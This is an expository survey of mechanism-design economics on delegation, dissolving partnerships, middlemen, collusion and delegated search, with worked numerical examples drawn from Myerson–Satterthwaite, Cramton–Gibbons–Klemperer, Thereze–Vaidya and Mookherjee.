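A mediator's task is hardest when one person owns the whole restaurant. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can then produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the restaurant more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money or someone has to trade at an expected loss. The seller gains by exaggerating what the restaurant is worth to them, and the buyer gains by understating what it is worth to them.

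A broker could make both of them honest by paying the seller the buyer's reported value and charging the buyer the seller's reported value, because neither could then influence their own price. But the broker would lose the whole gain from every sale, an average loss of 1/6 with uniform values, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy is enough. Without a subsidy, the best procedure makes a sale only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4, and it captures 84 per cent of the possible gains, the same as the housemates' best procedure. One equilibrium of the double auction achieves this.

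The result depends on values that can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale, and a delegate could offer that price as easily as a broker could. The result also depends on payoffs being linear in money. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) instead assume that people want the good more as they get richer. They find that efficient trade is possible if payoffs don't depend too strongly on private information.

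Shared ownership makes the mediator's task easier because a partner who may end up either buying or selling has less reason to lie. A false value that improves the terms of a purchase worsens the terms of a sale. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) proved that a mediator can always dissolve an equal partnership efficiently if the partners' values come from the same distribution.

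In their bidding game for two equal partners, each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the restaurant and pays the other the difference between the bids. If the partners' values are uniformly distributed, a partner with value $v$ bids $v^2/2$ in equilibrium. With values of 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, so the first partner pays 0.24 for the second's half, which the second values at 0.20.

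If the shares are unequal, the smaller partner first pays the larger one a fixed sum. When values are uniformly distributed, this sum is a quarter of the difference between their shares, and the game works as long as neither partner owns more than about 79 per cent. The limit may be lower for other distributions, but Thereze and Vaidya cite a later result that a limit of 75 per cent always works.

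Cramton and colleagues had in mind the US government's plan to allocate mobile telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, the applicants are like equal partners in the licence, but afterwards the winner owns it alone and resale can no longer be fully efficient. The applicants would therefore do better to form a cartel and play the bidding game among themselves.

### The only prices that work

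Without a mediator, one partner, the delegate, offers the other, the agent, a menu from a list the principal permits. By Thereze and Vaidya's theorem, whatever the delegate's value is, the agent must be willing to take part and choose honestly. This requirement and the balanced budget leave the principal only one set of menus to consider.

Each menu lets the agent either buy the delegate's share at an ask price $a$ or sell their own share at a bid price $b$. Buying gives the agent $\theta_2-a$ and selling gives them $b$, so they buy if $\theta_2$ is greater than $a+b$. For the restaurant to go to the partner who values it more, $a+b$ must equal $\theta_1$.

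The delegate then gets the same payoff whichever option the agent picks. If the agent buys, the delegate receives $a$. If the agent sells, the delegate pays $b$ for a restaurant worth $\theta_1$ to him, which leaves him with $\theta_1-b=a$.

As in the purchasing model, honesty determines how fast his payoff rises with his type. The rate is his chance of ending up with the restaurant, $F_2(\theta_1)$, where $F_2$ is the distribution of the agent's value. The ask price is therefore

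$$a(\theta_1)=a(0)+I(\theta_1),\qquad I(\theta_1)=\int_0^{\theta_1}F_2(v)\,dv.$$

Only $a(0)$ remains. A delegate who places no value on the restaurant always has to sell, even to an agent who values it at almost nothing, so he can't charge more than zero. *Delegated Contracts* (2025), an earlier version of Thereze and Vaidya's paper, gives this argument. He wouldn't pay the agent to take his share either, so $a(0)=0$. The only possible prices are

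$$a(\theta_1)=I(\theta_1),\qquad b(\theta_1)=\theta_1-I(\theta_1).$$

With uniform values, $I(\theta_1)=\theta_1^2/2$. A delegate with a value of 0.2 must offer to sell his half for 0.02 or to buy the agent's half for 0.18. Either way he ends up with 0.02. If he refuses to take part, he keeps his half, which is worth 0.10 to him. In this example, every delegate with a value below 1 would rather refuse.

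The problem remains under other distributions. A delegate with a very low value almost never keeps the restaurant, so a slightly higher value hardly raises his payoff. But what he gives up by taking part rises in proportion to his value. If he owns any share, he will therefore refuse to take part when his value is low enough.

The agent can own part of the asset, but not too much of it. The agent's worst case is when both values are close to 1 and the delegate's is slightly higher. The agent would then have to sell for a bid close to $\mu_2$, the mean of the agent's own distribution, and will refuse if their share is worth more than that.

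Proposition 3 of Thereze and Vaidya puts the two conditions together. The efficient outcome is achievable through a delegate exactly when

$$r_1=0\quad\text{and}\quad r_2\le\mu_2.$$

Corollary 1 applies this to the two standard cases. If the principal owns the whole asset, she loses nothing by delegating. For example, a city that wants to give a site to one of two charities can let one of them make the offer. With uniform values, a delegate with a value of 0.6 offers the agent a choice between taking the site for 0.18 and receiving 0.42 to leave it to the delegate. But if the delegate and the agent together own the whole asset, efficiency is impossible. It would require the delegate to own nothing, so the agent would own everything, and a share of 1 is always greater than the mean.

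### When part of an asset is worth little

The impossibility result assumes that half the restaurant is worth half as much as the whole. *Delegated Contracts* also considers partners who care about control and place no value on a stake of 50 per cent or less. Two equal partners then give up nothing of value by taking part, so either can act as the delegate and the prices above work.

With a 60/40 split, the outcome depends on which partner is the delegate. Suppose 60 per cent gives its owner a fifth of the value of the whole. If the majority partner is the delegate, he will refuse whenever his value is low. If the minority partner is the delegate, he gives up nothing, and with uniform values the majority partner will always accept, because a fifth is less than the mean value of 1/2. *Delegated Contracts* proves more generally that if the mean value is at least 1/2 and efficiency is possible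 with the majority partner as delegate, it is also possible with the minority partner as delegate.

When both sides can use a good at once, like the housemates' painted room, they cannot reach an efficient outcome through a delegate, even if neither side owns anything. But a centralised mechanism without a subsidy cannot reach one either.

### Naming a single price

Many partnership agreements include a rule for breaking a deadlock. Under a clause known as the "Texas shootout", one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. It resembles the rule for sharing a cake in which one child cuts and the other chooses.

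The partner who names the price has a reason to distort it. If he values the restaurant highly, he will probably buy, so he names a price below his value; if he values it little, he will probably sell, so he names a price above his value. With uniform values and equal shares, his best price for the whole restaurant is halfway between his own value and 1/2. If his value is 0.8, he names 0.65, and an agent with a value of 0.7 buys him out despite valuing the restaurant less. Cramton and colleagues criticise the clause for such mistakes.

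The efficient menus remove this incentive by separating the two prices. The delegate still chooses only one number, $\lambda$, which sets a bid of $\lambda-\lambda^2/2$ and an ask of $\lambda^2/2$. If he raises $\lambda$ slightly, the bid rises at the rate $1-\lambda$, and he pays it with probability $\lambda$. The ask rises at the rate $\lambda$, and he receives it with probability $1-\lambda$. The two effects cancel, so he has no reason to set $\lambda$ to anything other than his own value. The prices must be linked because a delegate who could choose them separately would bid too little and ask too much.

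An advantage of the shootout is that both partners are always willing to take part in this example. The restaurant goes to the partner who values it less one time in eight, but mostly when the two values are close, so the partners still capture 15/16 of the possible gain. The impossibility of full efficiency therefore need not mean a large loss.

The partners could still use the efficient prices in an agreement they sign before they know their values. On average, the delegate would end up with 1/6 and the agent with 1/2. If a coin toss decides who makes the offer, each partner expects 1/3, which is more than the average value of half the restaurant, 1/4, so both would sign. A court would have to hold the delegate to the agreement, since he would almost always want to back out once he knew his value. Thereze and Vaidya's result excludes this solution because it assumes that he can refuse at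 that point.

### Paying for an efficient split

A principal with money of her own can pay the partners to take part. Thereze and Vaidya give a formula for the least she must spend on average if the restaurant always has to go to the right partner. With uniform values, and with $r$ as the delegate's share, it reduces to

$$\frac16-\frac{r(1-r)}2.$$

The corresponding figure for a mediator, from Cramton and colleagues' condition, is

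$$\frac16-r(1-r).$$

In the table, a negative number means that money is left over.

| Delegate's share | Subsidy with a mediator | Subsidy through the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.083 | 0.042 |
| 40% or 60% | −0.073 | 0.047 |
| 25% or 75% | −0.021 | 0.073 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Equal partners need a subsidy of 1/24 to divide the asset efficiently through a delegate, while a mediator would need no subsidy and would have 1/12 left over. With a single owner, both methods need a subsidy of 1/6. The broker's scheme for a single owner makes honesty best for each side whatever the other's value is, and neither side can lose by taking part. It therefore meets the agent's stricter conditions without a larger subsidy.

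The cheapest subsidised scheme is a Texas shootout with a reward for honesty. The delegate names a price $\lambda$ for the whole restaurant, the agent buys or sells at that price, and the principal pays the delegate $(\lambda-r)^2/2$. For equal partners ($r=1/2$), the reward rises from zero at a price of 1/2 to 1/8 at a price of 0 or 1, which exactly offsets the delegate's incentive to move the price towards 1/2. The clause can therefore keep a single price if outside money funds the reward.

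### Which partner should make the offer

With uniform values, the subsidy is the same whichever partner is the delegate. In other cases, the principal can save money by choosing the right partner.

Proposition 4 compares equal partners whose values have the same mean but different spreads. The partner with the more predictable value should be the delegate, who makes the offer. When the agent's values are widely spread, a delegate with a low value still has a fair chance of keeping the restaurant, so he needs less money to take part. The agent's subsidy depends only on the mean of the delegate's values, which is the same whichever partner makes the offer. The proposition is printed with the partners reversed, but the proof and the subsidy formula both support the answer given here.

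For example, suppose one partner's value is uniform and the other's has a triangular distribution that peaks at 1/2. The subsidy is 1/48 if the partner with the triangular distribution makes the offer and 3/48 if the other partner does.

Proposition 5 compares partners with unequal shares whose values come from the same distribution. A larger share makes the delegate harder to satisfy and the agent easier. The partner with the smaller share should make the offer if high values are more common than low ones, and the partner with the larger share should make it if low values are more common.

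Suppose values have density $2v$, so that high values are more common, and the partners own 25 and 75 per cent. The subsidy is 0.050 if the smaller partner makes the offer and 0.066 if the larger one does. A principal who could also choose the shares would give the delegate a share of $F(\mu)$, the probability that a value is below the mean. (The proposition has the inverse function, $F^{-1}(\mu)$, but the proof gives $F(\mu)$.) In this example that share is 4/9, which reduces the subsidy to 0.035. A mediator has no reason to depart from equal shares, because the partnerships that a mediator can dissolve are centred on equal shares.

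### What the mediator adds

In the bidding game, neither partner learns the other's bid before committing, so the mediator can impose losses in some cases and make up for them in others. Suppose two equal partners value the whole asset at 0.8 and 0.7. They bid 0.32 and 0.245, so the second partner gives up a half worth 0.35 and receives only 0.075. The second partner would have refused after seeing the first bid. But before the bids are opened, that partner expects about 0.41 from the game, more than the half's 0.35.

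An agent who sees the delegate's offer first can avoid every such loss by walking away, as the supplier did in the two-version example. Without outside money, the delegate must bear the cost of preventing this, and he refuses when his value is low.

For equal partners, any mediator trusted to keep the two bids sealed can run the bidding game, because the rule that the winner pays the difference is the same for every distribution of values. Unequal partners need a mediator who can also work out the initial payment, which depends on the distribution. Cramton and colleagues call this disappointing, because the partners probably know the distribution better than the designer does. They also study a simpler auction without an initial payment, in which the higher bidder pays the other partner half of the winning bid. It always works for equal partners, but with uniform values it fails once one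 partner owns more than about 58 per cent.

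## When the principal cannot see or restrict the menus

So far, the principal could see every offer and block any she had not permitted, but she often has less control. For example, a government that hires a main contractor rarely sees what the contractor offers his subcontractors. Thereze and Vaidya list weaker instruments that a principal may still have: observing what each party produces, limiting the final outcomes, or changing what the agent gets if it refuses to deal.

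### Two mark-ups

Suppose a unit of a good is worth $100 to the principal. The supplier's cost of making it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and only the supplier knows it. The delegate is now a middleman who keeps whatever he doesn't pay the supplier.

If the principal bought directly, her best offer would be $50. The supplier would accept half the time, so she would gain $25 on average. She could gain as much through a delegate whose menus she controls by permitting only an offer of $50 and reimbursing him for it.

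Now suppose she sees only whether the unit arrives, and pays the delegate $P$ dollars on delivery. If he offers the supplier $w$, he earns $P-w$ with probability $w/100$, so his best offer is $P/2$. Her expected payoff is therefore

$$(100-P)\frac{P}{200},$$

which is highest at $P=50$. He then offers the supplier $25.

| | Direct purchase | Through a delegate she can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Price she pays | $50 | $50 |
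| Price the supplier gets | $50 | $25 |
| Chance of a purchase | 50% | 25% |
| Her average gain | $25 | $12.50 |
| Delegate's average gain | – | $6.25 |
| Supplier's average gain | $12.50 | $3.13 |

The loss comes from two mark-ups on the supplier's cost. A buyer who can't observe a supplier's cost $\theta$ does best to treat it as

$$\theta+\frac{F(\theta)}{f(\theta)},$$

a standard formula that Kim, Rodivilov and Shin (2023), in *Gaining Control by Losing Control*, also use. The added term reflects the profit that the buyer must leave to suppliers with lower costs. In this example it equals the cost itself, so the delegate treats a cost of $20 as $40. The principal can't observe his costs either, so she doubles the figure again, to $80. As a result, she buys only when the supplier's cost is below $25 instead of $50. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*,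 calls this the "double marginalization of rents". In this example, each further middleman would halve her gain again.

### Charging the delegate in advance

The principal can avoid the second mark-up by charging the delegate $25 before he contacts the supplier and then paying him the full $100 on delivery. He now gains as much from a purchase as she would, so he offers the supplier $50. His expected earnings of $25 cover the fee, and she gains $25 whether or not the supplier accepts.

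The delegate bears all the risk, ending up $25 ahead if the supplier accepts and $25 behind if it refuses. He also has to sign before he learns anything from the supplier. If he could approach the supplier first, he would pay the fee only when a purchase was certain, so the fee would merely reduce his price on delivery and both mark-ups would return.

Mookherjee describes two models in which an advance fee can't solve the problem. In McAfee and McMillan's 1995 model, the middleman knows no more about the supplier's cost than the principal does, but she can't make him take a loss. In Faure-Grimaud and Martimort's 2001 model, he can take a loss but dislikes risk, so the principal has to compensate him for the risk or give him less reason to care about her profit.

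Even a small advance fee can help. If the delegate can afford to lose only $6.25, the principal can charge him that amount and pay $50 on delivery. He breaks even on average, and her gain rises from $12.50 to $18.75, which recovers half of her loss.

### When delegation matches direct control

A main contractor often does part of the work himself, which gives him another way to depart from what the principal wants. He can keep work that a subcontractor could do for less. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that delegation can still match direct control if the principal can monitor enough of the production and the parties sign their contracts in the right order. Mookherjee sets out three conditions:

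- The principal observes either how much the delegate produces himself or what he pays the supplier.
- The delegate signs with her before he communicates or contracts with the supplier.
- He is neutral towards risk, and she can make him bear a loss.

Suppose the principal needs one unit whatever it costs. The delegate can make it himself or buy it from the supplier. Each knows only their own cost. The two costs are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If the principal dealt with both directly, she could hold an auction in which the party with the lower cost makes the unit and receives the other's cost as payment. She would pay $66.67 on average.

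If the principal instead pays the delegate a fixed price and observes nothing else, he subcontracts too little. A delegate whose own cost is $80 offers the supplier only $40, so he does the work himself even when the supplier could do it for $50. The principal has to pay $75 to be sure every type of delegate will sign.

She can correct this if she sees what he pays the supplier. She offers him $50 plus half of that payment. If his own cost is $c$ and he offers the supplier $w$, subcontracting saves him on average

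$$\left(c-\frac w2\right)\frac{w}{100},$$

which is highest at $w=c$. The party with the lower cost now always makes the unit. The reimbursements average $16.67, so she pays $66.67 in total, the same as in the auction. She could also achieve this by observing only who made the unit. She would then offer the delegate a choice of bonuses for subcontracting, with a lower fixed payment attached to each higher bonus.

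The other two conditions matter too. A delegate with a cost of $80 earns $10 if the supplier accepts but loses $30 if it refuses. He gains $2 on average, so he signs, but he would back out after a refusal if he could. If he could hear from the supplier before signing, even the simple fixed price would have to rise from $75 to $100 to guarantee delivery.

Mookherjee reports that all three conditions are generally necessary. But the principal doesn't need to monitor who produces what if the delegate and the supplier make parts that she needs in fixed proportions, such as hulls and engines, because the delegate then can't keep work that belongs to the supplier. Mookherjee and Reichelstein later showed that the three conditions are also enough for longer chains of delegation if production divides neatly into departments.

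Firms do pay for this kind of monitoring. Mookherjee cites Arruñada, Garicano and Vázquez (2001), who studied contracts between car manufacturers and dealers in Spain. The dealers set their own prices, but the manufacturers could inspect the dealers' staff and machinery, and most could audit their accounts.

These arrangements at best match direct control. Melumad and colleagues later found that delegation can outperform it when contracts can list only a few contingencies.

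### A middleman who knows the suppliers' costs

The middleman in the first example knew no more about the supplier than the principal did. If he instead knows the costs of two suppliers exactly, hiring him is like merging them into one. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2004) found that this hurts the principal if the two suppliers make substitutes, because they no longer compete.

A middleman can help the principal if she needs both products. A middleman who handles both takes into account that a higher price for one makes the other's sale less likely, which separate suppliers ignore. But Mookherjee notes that the proof relies on restrictive assumptions about how costs are distributed, because a middleman who knows both costs also has more ways to misreport them.

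The principal may also have no reason to give an informed middleman any authority. She could ask him for the suppliers' costs and then deal with the suppliers herself. If he has no stake in the answer, he can tell her the truth, and she doesn't have to pay the suppliers more than their costs. The standard theory therefore can't explain managers who produce nothing themselves, unless those managers can make secret deals with the people they supervise.

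### Secret side deals

Suppose a job is worth $120 to the principal. It costs the supplier either $20 or $60, with equal probability, and the delegate knows which. If he reports honestly, she can pay the supplier exactly its cost and gain $80 on average.

A low-cost supplier would pay the delegate up to $40 to report a high cost. To prevent this, the principal has to offer the delegate $40 for each report of a low cost. The job then costs her $60 whether the supplier's cost is low or high, and her gain falls to $60. She would do just as well by paying the delegate $60 and letting him deal with the supplier, or by offering the supplier $60 and not hiring a delegate. With one supplier and a fully informed delegate, the two can act as one party against her, so the delegate's knowledge is of no use to her.

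Side deals also undermine the reimbursement scheme. If the principal reimburses half of what the delegate pays the supplier, the delegate and supplier can inflate the invoice and share the extra 50 cents she pays on each added dollar. Controlling the menus doesn't prevent side deals either, as the hidden refund in the two-version example showed.

Mookherjee explains that most models of collusion follow Tirole (1986) in assuming that the parties honor their secret agreements. These agreements are still limited because one party may not know what the other would accept. In more recent models, one party (here the delegate) proposes the side deal whether or not the principal has delegated to him. The principal then never does worse under direct control than under delegation, since the principal can always offer a contract to the delegate alone and let him contract with the supplier.

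Direct control may do better because the principal can also give the supplier an alternative to the side deal. In the first example, a supplier with a standing right to sell to the principal for $50 would refuse the middleman's $25. Whether such a right helps depends on what the delegate knows. Celik studied a delegate who can narrow the supplier's cost to a range. This delegate buys too little, to limit the profit he must leave the supplier. An alternative that is worth more to low-cost suppliers gives them less reason to exaggerate their costs, so the delegate buys more. Celik therefore found that delegation is generally worse than direct control.

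Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) reached the opposite result. Their model has only two possible costs and a delegate who receives one of two imperfect signals about them. There, giving the supplier an alternative doesn't help, and delegation always does as well as direct control. Mookherjee and Tsumagari found the same for a delegate who knows the costs of two suppliers exactly. But they found that delegating to one of the suppliers is always worse than dealing with both, because that supplier keeps too much of the work.

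When the problem is hidden effort rather than hidden costs, delegating to a producer can work. Baliga and Sjöström (1998) studied two workers, one of whom can see whether the other is working. The principal can't see this and can't pay either of them less than zero. In many cases, she does best to pay only one worker and let that worker pay the other. This fails when the worker she pays would rather keep all the money, even if the other then shirks.

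Laffont and Martimort (1998) make a stronger case for delegation. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, a principal who can't pay her workers different wages can't prevent collusion if she contracts with each of them directly. If she delegates to one of them, the wages can differ, which blocks the collusion. But Mookherjee points out that the comparison also changes who has the bargaining power. The delegate proposes the side deal under delegation, while a neutral outsider proposes it under direct control. Some of delegation's advantage may therefore come from this assumption. In 2006, Mookherjee still considered the reasons for the conflicting results on collusion unclear.

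### Limits on outcomes alone

A principal who can't control the menus may still be able to rule out certain results. The maximum price for each quantity in the purchasing problem was a limit of this kind.

Malladi studies a policymaker who relies on an official to decide who gets what. Applicants have to provide evidence that is burdensome to produce, and the official decides how much evidence to require for each possible award. The policymaker can restrict only the awards. Malladi finds that the policymaker always does better by setting a suitable minimum award than by giving the official complete freedom, however their aims differ.

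Suppose an office gives $100 to applicants who complete a long form and nothing to anyone else. To discourage people with little need, the form must take time and effort that they value at $100 or more. If the office has to give everyone a minimum award of $40, completing the form earns them only another $60, so the form can be shorter. Applicants with a real need save time, but the office now pays $40 to people it would otherwise have turned away.

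Malladi finds that when the official and the policymaker disagree only about how to weigh mistaken awards against the burden on applicants, the value of the minimum depends sharply on which of these the official cares about more.

### Rights for the agent

The principal can also influence a deal by improving what the agent gets if it rejects the deal. Dworczak and Muir (2024), in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, study this method for a resource that someone else controls. The agent first makes an investment that affects how much it values the resource. The party in control, who has the delegate's role here, then chooses the terms of trade that are best for him at that point. The principal wants the agent to invest efficiently, but she can choose only the rights the agent has if it rejects those terms.

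Suppose a site is worth $50 to a firm, or $100 if the firm first spends $30 on equipment that is useless elsewhere. The investment is worthwhile, but once the firm has made it, a delegate who knows the site's value can charge the full $100. The firm would then lose its $30, so it doesn't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

The principal can solve it by giving the firm the right to buy the site for $65. The delegate can no longer charge more than that, so the firm invests and gains $5. Giving the firm the site for free would also make it invest, but the delegate would receive no money. According to the 2023 version by Dworczak and Muir, the best menu contains at most two kinds of rights, one of which is an option to own, which lets the agent buy control of the resource at a price fixed in advance. Full ownership is usually not the best right to give.

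### A commitment to a third party

A contract with an outsider can enlarge the set of possible outcomes, as Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap show in *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade* (2026). In their model, a buyer makes a single offer to a seller, and each knows only their own value or cost. Before learning its cost, the seller signs a public, irrevocable contract with a third party, such as the owner of a patent the seller uses. The contract sets a royalty that depends on the buyer's offer and on whether the sale happens. A negative royalty is a payment to the seller.

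Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Without a contract, the buyer offers half of his value, and many worthwhile sales fail.

If the third party matches every dollar the buyer pays, the buyer still offers half of his value, but the seller now receives the full value. The seller therefore sells whenever its cost is below the buyer's value, which is efficient. The third party covers its payments by charging the seller $16.67 in advance.

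A different royalty benefits the seller. If the seller accepts an offer of $p$, it owes $200-3p$. It keeps nothing from an offer of $50, but it receives $100 from an offer of $75 because the royalty is then −$25. The buyer responds by offering $25 plus half his value, or nothing if his value is below $50. The royalties average zero, so the seller pays no advance fee.

| Average gain | No contract | Contract best for the buyer | Contract best for the seller |
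|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $8.33 | $16.67 | $4.17 |
| Seller | $4.17 | $0 | $8.33 |
| Total | $12.50 | $16.67 | $12.50 |

Efficient trade is possible here, despite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the seller signs before it knows its cost and can't withdraw later. Thereze and Vaidya's principal could only remove options from a menu, but the third party can also change what each option is worth to the seller. Basford and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, royalties can achieve anything that a menu of rights for the seller can.

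The seller would gain more without a contract, so it has no reason to sign the one that is best for the buyer. Basford and colleagues suggest that a government might impose similar terms through a licence. They compare this to offshore oil leases in the United States, where companies pay a large sum in advance and may later get relief from royalties.

Both contracts have to be public and final. Suppose a seller with a cost of $20 receives an offer of $50 under the seller's best contract. The seller should refuse, because the royalty would take the entire price. But the seller and the third party could together gain $30 by cancelling the royalty and accepting the offer. A buyer who expects them to do this will go back to offering half of his value. He will do the same if he can't see the contract, because he has no reason to believe it contains a royalty.

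## Simple rules for a principal with little knowledge and few contracts

The schemes so far often require a separate menu for each type of delegate, and the principal has to know how likely each need and cost is before she can set the prices. Many principals can't write that many contracts or don't have that knowledge. Simpler rules can still help them, and some come with a guarantee. The strength of a guarantee depends on what it is measured against, since half of the best possible result is a much stronger promise than half of what a poorly informed principal could achieve.

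### Few contracts

A contract that depends on circumstances is a list of "if this happens, do that" statements. Melumad and colleagues call each "if" a contingency and assume that long lists cost too much to write and enforce. Delegation can't beat direct control when contracts can be any length, because the principal can ask for full reports. With a short list, the reports have to be coarse, but a delegate still knows his own cost exactly and can act on it without writing it down.

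The principal in the earlier example needs one unit, which the delegate can make himself or buy from the supplier. Each cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and with unlimited contracts she pays $66.67 on average.

Now suppose her contracts can cover only two contingencies, that the supplier makes the unit or that the delegate does. If she deals with both directly, she offers the supplier $50 and pays the delegate $100 if the supplier refuses. This costs her $75 on average. The ideal offer to the supplier would equal the delegate's cost, but with only two contingencies she can't ask the delegate what that cost is.

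The principal does better by letting the delegate choose what to offer the supplier. She pays him $43.75 if he makes the unit and $93.75 if the supplier does. A delegate with a cost of $20 then offers the supplier $35, and one with a cost of $80 offers $65. His offer rises with his cost only half as much as it should, but this is still better than a fixed price, which doesn't respond to his cost at all. The principal pays $68.75 on average under this arrangement.

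Melumad and colleagues describe this as a flexibility gain that outweighs a control loss, which is the delegate's tendency to offer the supplier too little. The $50 bonus for subcontracting corrects that tendency on average, but the right bonus depends on the delegate's cost, and the contract can't list every cost.

If more contingencies are allowed, the delegate can first report which of several equal ranges his cost falls in. The table applies their approach to these uniform costs.

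| Cost ranges the delegate can report | Average payment under direct control | Average payment through the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| One (no report) | $75.00 | $68.75 |
| Two | $68.75 | $67.19 |
| Three | $67.59 | $66.90 |
| Unlimited | $66.67 | $66.67 |

In this example, delegation does as well as direct control that uses twice as many ranges. The figures for direct control assume that the supplier responds after the delegate has reported. If the supplier and the delegate each had two possible reports and had to report at the same time, the principal would pay $70.37 instead of $68.75.

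Melumad and colleagues prove that delegation does at least as well as this kind of direct control for any number of contingencies. Delegation does strictly better if the supplier's reports are useful and the two parties' tasks have to fit together. If the tasks are unrelated, the delegate's knowledge of his own cost doesn't help determine what the supplier should do.

The result holds only under the same conditions that let delegation match direct control with unlimited contracts, including that the principal can see who makes what. If she can't see this, she can't pay the bonus, so delegation costs her $75 again and direct control with two ranges is cheaper. She still needs to know how the costs are distributed to set the payments.

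One objection is that the number of contingencies is a poor measure of complexity because, as Hart and Holmström point out, a simple formula can cover endless contingencies. The earlier scheme that reimbursed half of what the delegate paid the supplier is an example. Melumad and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that many contracts depend on things like quality and technology, which don't fit a simple formula. Their argument for delegation is therefore strongest when the terms have to be listed one by one.

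### Leaving some cases for later

A principal with a short menu can also leave some cases out and deal with them if they arise. *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment* (Tangerås and Gick, 2023) studies a regulator who can offer a firm fewer contracts than the firm has possible costs. She may add an escape clause, which lets a firm that reports a high cost drop the original menu and receive a new offer.

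Suppose $q$ units are worth $10q-q^2/2$ to a buyer, and the firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The buyer can write only one contract in advance.

| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract | 6 units for 24 | 6 units for 24 | 18 |
| One contract and an escape clause | 8 units for 28 | 6 units for 24, offered later | 19 |
| Two contracts | 8 units for 24 | 4 units for 16 | 20 |

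A firm that uses the clause reveals that its cost is high, so the buyer then offers the deal that is best for her, 6 units for 24. A low-cost firm could earn 12 by pretending to have a high cost, so the advance contract must also give it 12. If the buyer could commit to ordering only 4 units from a high-cost firm, pretending would earn only 8. The escape clause therefore recovers half of what she loses by having one contract instead of two.

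The buyer would do worse if she made all her offers after hearing the firm's cost, because a firm that admitted to a low cost would receive a price that just covered it. Firms would expect this and misreport, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. The advance contract protects a low-cost firm from this effect, so the escape clause should apply to high costs.

Tangerås and Gick find that the buyer never needs more than two different later contracts, however many costs the clause covers. A vague clause can therefore work almost as well as a detailed one if each cost is unlikely. Swedish electricity law has such a clause. It lets a network owner ask the regulator to change its revenue cap if circumstances justify a substantial increase, and it leaves the terms of the new cap open.

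The gain is relative to the best menu of the same length without an escape clause. The principal still needs to know how likely each cost is. An escape clause isn't always worthwhile, but it is if she cares enough about producing the right quantity relative to limiting the firm's profit. It also requires her to make another offer later, so a principal who can act only once can't use one.

### A delegate who finds the options

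Sometimes the principal doesn't know the options and needs the delegate to find them. For example, a division might look at several suppliers and propose one. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, the delegate examines $n$ options and proposes one, which the principal can accept or reject. She sees what the proposed option is worth to her, but not the options he left out. The delegate prefers any accepted option to none.

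The principal can announce a threshold $\theta$ and accept any proposal worth at least that much to her. Let $M$ be the highest value any option has for her. If she sets $\theta$ at the median of $M$, her expected value is at least half of $\mathbb{E}[M]$, where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is what she would expect if she could see every option and choose for herself.

The proof is short if the options are independent and their values vary continuously. With probability 1/2, at least one option passes the threshold. The delegate then proposes one that passes, so the principal gets at least $\theta$. This contributes at least $\theta/2$ to her expected payoff.

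She may also get something above the threshold. If option $i$ is the only one that passes, the delegate has to propose it, and she gets the full excess $(x_i-\theta)^+$, meaning the amount by which $x_i$ exceeds $\theta$, or zero if it doesn't. The probability that no other option passes is at least 1/2, and it doesn't depend on $x_i$. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

$$\frac{\theta}{2}+\frac12\sum_i\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-\theta)^+\right]\;\ge\;\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\theta+(M-\theta)^+\right]\;\ge\;\frac12\,\mathbb{E}[M].$$

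The first inequality holds because the sum includes the excess of the best option. The second holds because $M$ is at most $\theta+(M-\theta)^+$. If some values have positive probability, she may have to reject proposals worth exactly $\theta$ rather than accept them, but one of these two rules always works.

The argument comes from a gambling problem in which a gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. If he takes the first prize above the median value of the best prize, he expects at least half as much as a prophet who knows all the prizes in advance. Delegated search is the same problem with the options arranged in the delegate's order of preference, because the delegate proposes his favorite among the options that the principal's rule accepts.

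Suppose there are two options, each equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1. The better one is worth 0.667 on average, and the median rule sets the threshold at 0.707. The table compares that threshold with others, for a delegate who always proposes the worse acceptable option and for one whose preferences are unrelated to the principal's.

| Threshold | Payoff if he proposes the worse acceptable option | Payoff if his preferences are unrelated to hers |
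|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.414 | 0.552 | 0.586 |
| 0.607 | 0.498 | 0.508 |
| 0.707 | 0.423 | 0.427 |

Even in the worst case, the median threshold gives her 63 per cent of the best value, well above the guaranteed half. But a threshold of 0.414 does much better here. The median rule is useful because its guarantee covers every distribution, but a principal who knows the distribution can often find a better threshold.

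In general, no threshold can guarantee the principal more than half of what she would get on average by always picking the best option. Suppose one option is certainly worth $100, and another has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Picking whichever turns out to be better would give her $199 on average. If the delegate prefers the safe option, she gets only $100 on average, whether her threshold allows that option or excludes it.

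The guarantee rises to about 63 per cent if the options come from the same continuous distribution and the delegate's values are independent of the principal's. She then lowers the threshold so that the probability of at least one option passing is about 63 per cent. In the two-option example, the threshold is 0.607. If she can also see what a proposal is worth to the delegate, she should set a higher threshold for proposals he likes more. With many options, this gets her close to 75 per cent.

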